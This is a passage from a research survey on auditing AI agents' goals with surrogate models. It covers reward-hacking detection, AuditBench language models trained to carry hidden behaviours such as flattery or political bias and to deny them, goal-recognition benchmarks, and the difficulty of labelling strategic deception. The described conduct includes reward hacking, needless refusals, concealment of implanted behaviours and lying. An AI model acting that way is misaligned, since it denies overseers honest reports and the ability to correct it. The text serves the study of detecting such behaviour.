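Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $\omega_i$ is its fixed effect on the reward. Beigi and colleagues wanted to find reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. They flagged each feature that raised the reward on examples of known hacking by at least two standard deviations more than usual.

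The method flagged 22 features for models that had learned to write needlessly long answers, and these fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. It flagged 19 for models that had become too cautious, including stock refusals and hedging. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward model's score and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules written for each kind.

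Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The features therefore identify something that affects behaviour. But they are features of the surrogate, and the trained model may not use anything like them to compute its answers. Beigi and colleagues claim only to recover a reward that explains how behaviour changed, not the exact training reward.

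The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it can trace the causes of a known problem but is less suited to finding an unexpected one. For the purchasing system, the missing reference model is a bigger obstacle. If the auditor substituted the public model on which the system was built, the recovered reward would reflect every change made to that model, including the house style for reports and the company's instructions, as well as the effects of any reward.

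### Behaviours implanted through transcripts

In the studies above, the researchers chose the rewards and largely looked for the property that those rewards measured. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an investigator can identify a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. For example, some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

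They implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations written by a version of Claude, half of them generated to demonstrate the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by imitating answers without confessions or through KTO, a stronger method that also penalises confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

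The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess matched. In most conditions the investigator also had a tool, such as one for reading the model's activations or for making the model continue a piece of text.

Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary questioning.

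With the weaker concealment training, tools that used the models' internals raised success on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference for conversation-trained ones. Document-trained models also confessed more readily. A likely reason is that they were trained on explicit descriptions of the behaviour, whereas the others were trained only on examples of it.

The conversation-trained models are in effect surrogates for Claude when it is instructed to show the behaviour. All of them displayed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model, so training on transcripts copied it. But it was not easy to identify in the copies, even for an investigator who could question them freely and examine their internals. Methods that work on models trained on written descriptions may therefore work much less well on a surrogate fitted to a log.

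The 22.2% is too pessimistic in one respect, because an auditor has no reason to train a surrogate to conceal anything, although the surrogate might still learn concealment from a log in which the agent denies its behaviour. It is also too optimistic, because half of the conversations were generated to display the behaviour, while a month of purchasing orders might contain only a few relevant decisions. Llama also started from different weights than Claude, and hidden traits usually pass only weakly between different base models, so the surrogate probably learned little beyond what the conversations showed.

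An auditor who fits a surrogate also has the log, which makes some of the tools redundant. One of the most successful tools made the model write the user's side of a conversation. For the models that praised Anthropic's staff, this produced users who claimed to work there, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts on a conversation-trained model with the weaker concealment training. The tool showed what kind of users appeared in the training conversations, which an auditor could learn by reading them.

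Tools can also create false leads. One tool altered the models' activations to make them more honest, and the altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% with this tool. An auditor who gets a confession by steering a surrogate towards honesty should therefore check the confession against the agent's recorded behaviour.

An investigator can guess correctly in AuditBench by identifying a model's behaviour without identifying its objective. For example, one group of models defers to users who are wrong. An agent could do this because it seeks approval or because it believes users usually know best, and the investigator's guess would count as correct in either case.

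## Testing a detector on agents whose goals are known

An observer can measure a detector's accuracy only on agents whose objectives the observer already knows, such as the hundred door-seekers and hundred red-seekers in the first section. The observer should fit surrogates to these agents in the same way as for the unknown agent, using logs of the same length. The observer should then train the detector on some of the agents and score it on the rest. The meaning of the score depends on which agents the observer held back.

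| Held back for the test | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|
| New runs of the same agents | The detector memorised particular runs |
| New agents trained in the same way | It identifies individual agents by their habits |
| Agents with another architecture or training algorithm | It relies on a side effect of one training method |
| Mazes with new layouts | It relies on features of the old mazes |

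Varying the training method matters most to an auditor, because the supplier won't have trained the purchasing system the way the auditor trained the labelled agents. Suppose one algorithm happens to produce door-seekers that bump into walls more often than red-seekers do. A detector that counts bumps will do well on new agents trained with that algorithm but fail on agents trained with another.

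The observer should also check the labels by running every labelled agent in mazes with a blue door and a red box. If the verdict is meant to describe what agents pursue, an agent that got its reward at doors but walks to the box is a red-seeker. The detector should not receive these runs unless the unknown agent's log contains similar ones. If that log comes only from mazes where both goals lead to the same behaviour, and the goals are equally common, a detector that is reliably right more than half the time must be using some side effect of training, such as the bumps.

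### Cloned policies and the assumption of optimality

Elhadad's GRAIL is a simple detector of this kind. It fits one policy $\pi_g$ to demonstrations of each candidate goal $g$. Given the first part of a new run, it picks the goal whose policy came closest to the agent's actions:

$$\hat g = \arg\max_g \; -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Elhadad compared GRAIL with GRAQL, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of every action for each goal. GRAQL then compares the agent's actions with the soft-optimal policy those values imply. It therefore assumes the agent is nearly optimal, while GRAIL assumes the agent behaves like the demonstrators.

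In one experiment, the agent started halfway up the western side of a grid, with one goal in the north-eastern corner and another in the south-eastern. It habitually went north first when heading for the northern goal and east first when heading for the southern one. Both routes were as short as possible. Given 20% to 40% of a run, every version of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while GRAQL's F1 score was only 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect.

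The assumption of optimality doesn't fully explain GRAQL's failure. No shortest route to the southern goal begins by going north, so an observer who worked out the shortest routes exactly would recognise the goal of every northbound run, guess only on the eastbound ones, and be right about three times in four. GRAQL had mostly explored routes that begin by going east, so its values for the northern route were probably poor. GRAIL also had an easy task. Each goal had ten runs, seven for fitting and three for testing, and with a fixed start and one habitual route per goal, the test runs can hardly have differed from the fitting runs.

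A second experiment added pointless turns before every move. The table gives F1 scores with six candidate goals, using behavioural cloning in GRAIL.

| Share of the run observed | GRAQL, direct runs | Cloning, direct runs | GRAQL, pointless turns | Cloning, pointless turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

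Cloning did worse than GRAQL when the agent was optimal and better when it wasn't, but the scores are imprecise. In the last row, the 95% confidence intervals for runs with pointless turns are 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL and 0.71 to 0.96 for cloning. In a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, GRAIL scored up to about 0.4 higher than a different recogniser based on reinforcement learning when the movements were noisy.

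The clones had learned from demonstrators with the same quirks as the test agents, and GRAQL had not, so these results show the value of matching demonstrations. An auditor may have none that match the purchasing system. GRAIL always selects one of the candidate goals, even when the agent has some other goal. An observer can guard against this by checking whether the winning clone predicts the rest of the run about as well as it predicts runs by labelled agents.

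A method can also allow for mistakes without demonstrations by modelling where they come from. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent searches for a plan until it uses up a random search budget, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. In one example, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its key on a nearby door and gets stuck, because it should have collected two more keys first. Their method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. The method would not help with the agent that goes north out of habit, since that agent's routes contain no planning errors.

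### Familiar and new agents

The simulated pedestrians of Doering and colleagues allow a comparison of two ways to predict a destination, on agents that were not in the training data. A network receives the current walk so far and some of the pedestrian's earlier walks, estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and uses these estimates to predict the destination. Bayesian inverse planning instead starts from how often the pedestrian visited each destination in the past and multiplies this by the probability of each observed step. It assumes that a pedestrian whose destination is $g$ steps to $v$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\mathrm{dist}(g,v))$.

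The table gives the percentage of correct answers, out of 24 destinations, when the pedestrians' false beliefs formed patterns that were absent from training.

| Method | Familiar, 25% of path | Familiar, 50% | Familiar, whole path | New, 25% of path | New, 50% | New, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past destination | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Network given only the current walk | 12.5 | 25.8 | 42.5 | 10.4 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
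| Network that estimates preferences and beliefs | 19.4 | 34.4 | 51.9 | 17.3 | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 24.8 | 34.0 | 94.4 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 94.2 |

Halfway along the path, the network that estimates preferences and beliefs does better on new pedestrians than on familiar ones. The Bayesian method improves by more, though it had only one number, $\beta$, to tune on the familiar pedestrians. The new pedestrians were therefore probably easier to predict, and the network's improvement does not show that it generalised without loss. A quarter of the way along, the network trails the Bayesian method by 5.4 points on familiar pedestrians and by 12.5 on new ones. A test on new agents should include a reference method that, like the Bayesian one, cannot have memorised the old agents.

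A quarter of the way through a walk, the network beats a prior based on past destinations by only three points on new pedestrians, so the observed part of the walk has added little to that prior.

The task should be easiest when the network is given the whole path, since the path ends at the destination, yet the network predicts the destination correctly only about half the time. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages its representation over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one. Easy cases like this are worth including in any test, because a failure on them points to a fault in the method rather than a lack of evidence.

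The Bayesian method benefits because these pedestrians do take nearly shortest paths. The new pedestrians differ from the familiar ones only in their preferences, and one simulator plans all their routes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either method would work on agents that plan differently.

### Controls

A detector can beat chance even when the surrogate has learned nothing about goals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

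Probes can produce similar artefacts. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a probe on each layer of the language model BERT to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probes clearly beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. The test calculates

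$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th of $B$ random networks. Twenty random networks are enough for a $p$-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

An observer can apply this test to a cloned policy by using untrained surrogates, like those in Karvonen's chess experiment, as the random networks.

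To estimate how high a score can be by luck, the observer shuffles the goal labels among the agents, keeping each agent's runs together, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The choice of layer must be repeated because trying more layers makes a high score by luck more likely. With 20 test agents and two equally common goals, guessing gets at least 15 right about 2% of the time, but the best of 12 layers reaches that score about 22% of the time if the layers' results are independent. Shuffling can't reveal that a detector relies on something like maze size, because it also breaks the link between goals and mazes.

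A detector trained on the raw trajectories, with the same labelled agents and as much tuning, is also a useful control. If it does as well as the detector trained on the surrogates, fitting surrogates was unnecessary for this purpose. If it does much better, the surrogates have lost information. Elhadad's experiments lack this control, so a classifier trained directly on the seven labelled runs per goal might have matched the clones.

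Finally, the observer should refit the surrogates with several random seeds. Doering and colleagues' network had to base its predictions on its estimates of preferences and beliefs, and it usually beat a similar network without that constraint in the tests with unfamiliar beliefs. But when they trained each network with five seeds and tested it on familiar pedestrians with familiar beliefs, the less constrained network was right 25.3% of the time and the constrained one 19.6%. The constrained network's accuracy also varied almost three times as much between seeds.

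Fitting ten surrogates to one agent, or recording a thousand of its runs, still tests the detector on only one agent. Twenty correct verdicts on twenty held-out agents are not conclusive, because a detector with a true accuracy of 86% would achieve this about 5% of the time.

### Changing an input in the agent

A surrogate should also predict how the agent responds when its surroundings change. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) tested this on agents trained to play 13 Atari games. The surrogates were decision trees that predicted the agent's action from the position and velocity of each object on the screen.

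For each of 200 recorded situations, they found the objects that mattered most to the surrogate's prediction. Without querying the agent, they replaced those objects' values with values from other situations, looking for the change that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original prediction. They then gave the agent the altered situation. The agent's action changed 72% of the time on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man.

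| Game | Surrogate's accuracy on new runs | Agent changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 98.1% | 46.8% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 86.0% |

The table shows why accuracy on recorded behaviour isn't enough. The surrogates for Gopher and Asterix predicted the agent almost perfectly, but more than half of the changes they singled out made no difference to its action. A surrogate can do this by relying on an object that usually moves together with the one the agent responds to. (Language models, too, can agree on answers while differing in which sentences affect them, as Chlenski and colleagues found.)

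The 72% is hard to interpret because Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report how often the agent changed its action after random alterations. An agent in a fast game might change its action after almost any alteration. The test also counts any change of action as a success, whether or not the surrogate predicted that change. A stricter test would include alterations that the surrogate predicts will have no effect, and would check each time whether the agent took the predicted action.

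In a test with simulated pedestrians, Doering and colleagues edited their network's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs to indicate that the pedestrian believed its actual destination was closed. Pedestrians in their simulator never walk to a place they believe is closed, so the predicted probability of that destination should have fallen to zero. Halfway along the path, it fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Both drops were statistically significant when the analysis treated every walk as independent, but the drop for familiar pedestrians was no longer significant when it used one average per pedestrian ($p = 0.052$). The belief estimate therefore had little influence on the network's predictions, and a statistically significant effect does not show that the network models belief faithfully.

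They also made matching edits in the simulator and let it choose the pedestrian's new destination. The network's first choice agreed with the simulator's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the test set, and the simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47%. Even a perfect network would not have agreed every time with the simulator, which chooses partly at random.

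### Scoring an inferred reward

If the detector outputs a reward function, the observer can compare it with the known reward. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. In the earlier example with states A and B, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour, but their correlation across the four state-action pairs is only 0.02.

The EPIC distance, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes potential shaping before making the comparison. It replaces each reward $R$ by

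$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the observer draws the states $S$ and $S'$ from one fixed distribution and the action $A$ from another. Potential shaping cancels out of this expression. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1. Using a correlation also removes differences of scale and constant offsets. EPIC ignores the environment's transition probabilities, however, so it can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically in that environment.

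STARC distances, which Skalse develops at length, take the transitions into account. One version adjusts each reward to

$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\big] - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and $S'$ now follows the real transition probabilities. It then divides the adjusted reward by its length and measures the distance between the two results, from 0 to 2. The distance is zero when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

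When the fixed policy chooses actions at random, the adjustment turns both the original and the shaped reward into the one found earlier by making the two rewards in each state sum to zero. The table shows how far three other rewards are from the original, first with the passage from A to B open and then with it blocked.

| Reward | Distance, passage open | Distance, passage blocked |
|---|---|---|
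| Shaped | 0 | 1.75 |
| Logarithm of the policy | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 for staying in A, otherwise 0 | 1.77 | 1.81 |

An observer who tested the inferred reward only in the original environment would give the shaped reward a perfect score. But if the passage were blocked, an agent with that reward would prefer to leave B and keep trying the door from A, because each attempt earns 9. The observer should therefore calculate the distance in every environment the conclusion is meant to cover.

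Other scores cannot replace the distance. All the rewards in the first two rows predict the agent's behaviour perfectly while the passage is open, and among the rewards Patel and colleagues recovered, the one that classified text best was not the closest to the training reward. A small distance shows that the method recovered the reward the experimenter supplied, but a trained agent may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents show.

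### When nobody agrees on the label

All of these tests need labels, and for some objectives there may be no agreed way to assign them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test detectors of strategic deception, in which a system deliberately creates a false belief to achieve some end. They argue that labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

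A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice misleads her, but it may have learned only a reflex. Given a prompt that cast it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing fiction. Given a prompt stating that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was so hard to persuade otherwise that Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its beliefs, in which case "I am Qwen" would not be a lie.

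The same difficulty affects goals in general. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can reasonably guess that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so their actions tell us something about their beliefs. With language models, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the desires.

One approach is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works when a model writes out a plan to deceive, but it labels every unwritten plan as honest, so it can't show that a detector finds anything a reader of the reasoning would miss. Another approach is to train a known objective or belief into a model. Smith and colleagues object that training directly shapes what the model does, and that finding out whether the model has adopted the belief requires the same tests as before. A third is to train a detector on simple cases and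 hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but point out that nobody could show this without clear examples of strategic deception to test it on.

The objection is weaker when the label describes something observable. For example, developers can look up the reward they used in training or the destination stored for a simulated pedestrian. But agents with such clear labels may be unlike the ones auditors worry about, and a detector's success on route-planning programs is weak evidence that it will work on language models.

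Labels based on behaviour under controlled changes can be used more widely. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining opens doors, and isn't trying to change what the owner believes. An auditor could build purchasing systems, run each with and without a monthly report, and label those that, when there is a report, pay more for a supplier its reader likes. A detector trained on these labels would predict how the unknown system behaves when nobody reads the report. It would not establish that the system represents approval as a goal, but the auditor could check its prediction if the system's supplier ever allowed the experiment. Smith and colleagues regard well-specified behaviours as a useful target that is more tractable than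 strategic deception, but different from it.

For people and other agents that the observer can't experiment on, Doering and colleagues suggest looking for events that change beliefs at a known time. If commuters change their routes only after an announcement that a station has closed, the change shows roughly when they came to believe it was closed. These estimates of timing are noisy for any one person, but may be accurate enough across many people to test a detector.

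Labels also can't be more specific than the behaviour that supports them. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. If nothing this person would do depends on whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, there may be no fact about which of these they believe. Likewise, if an agent would act the same in every available test whether it sought doors or exits, the observer should give both goals a single label.
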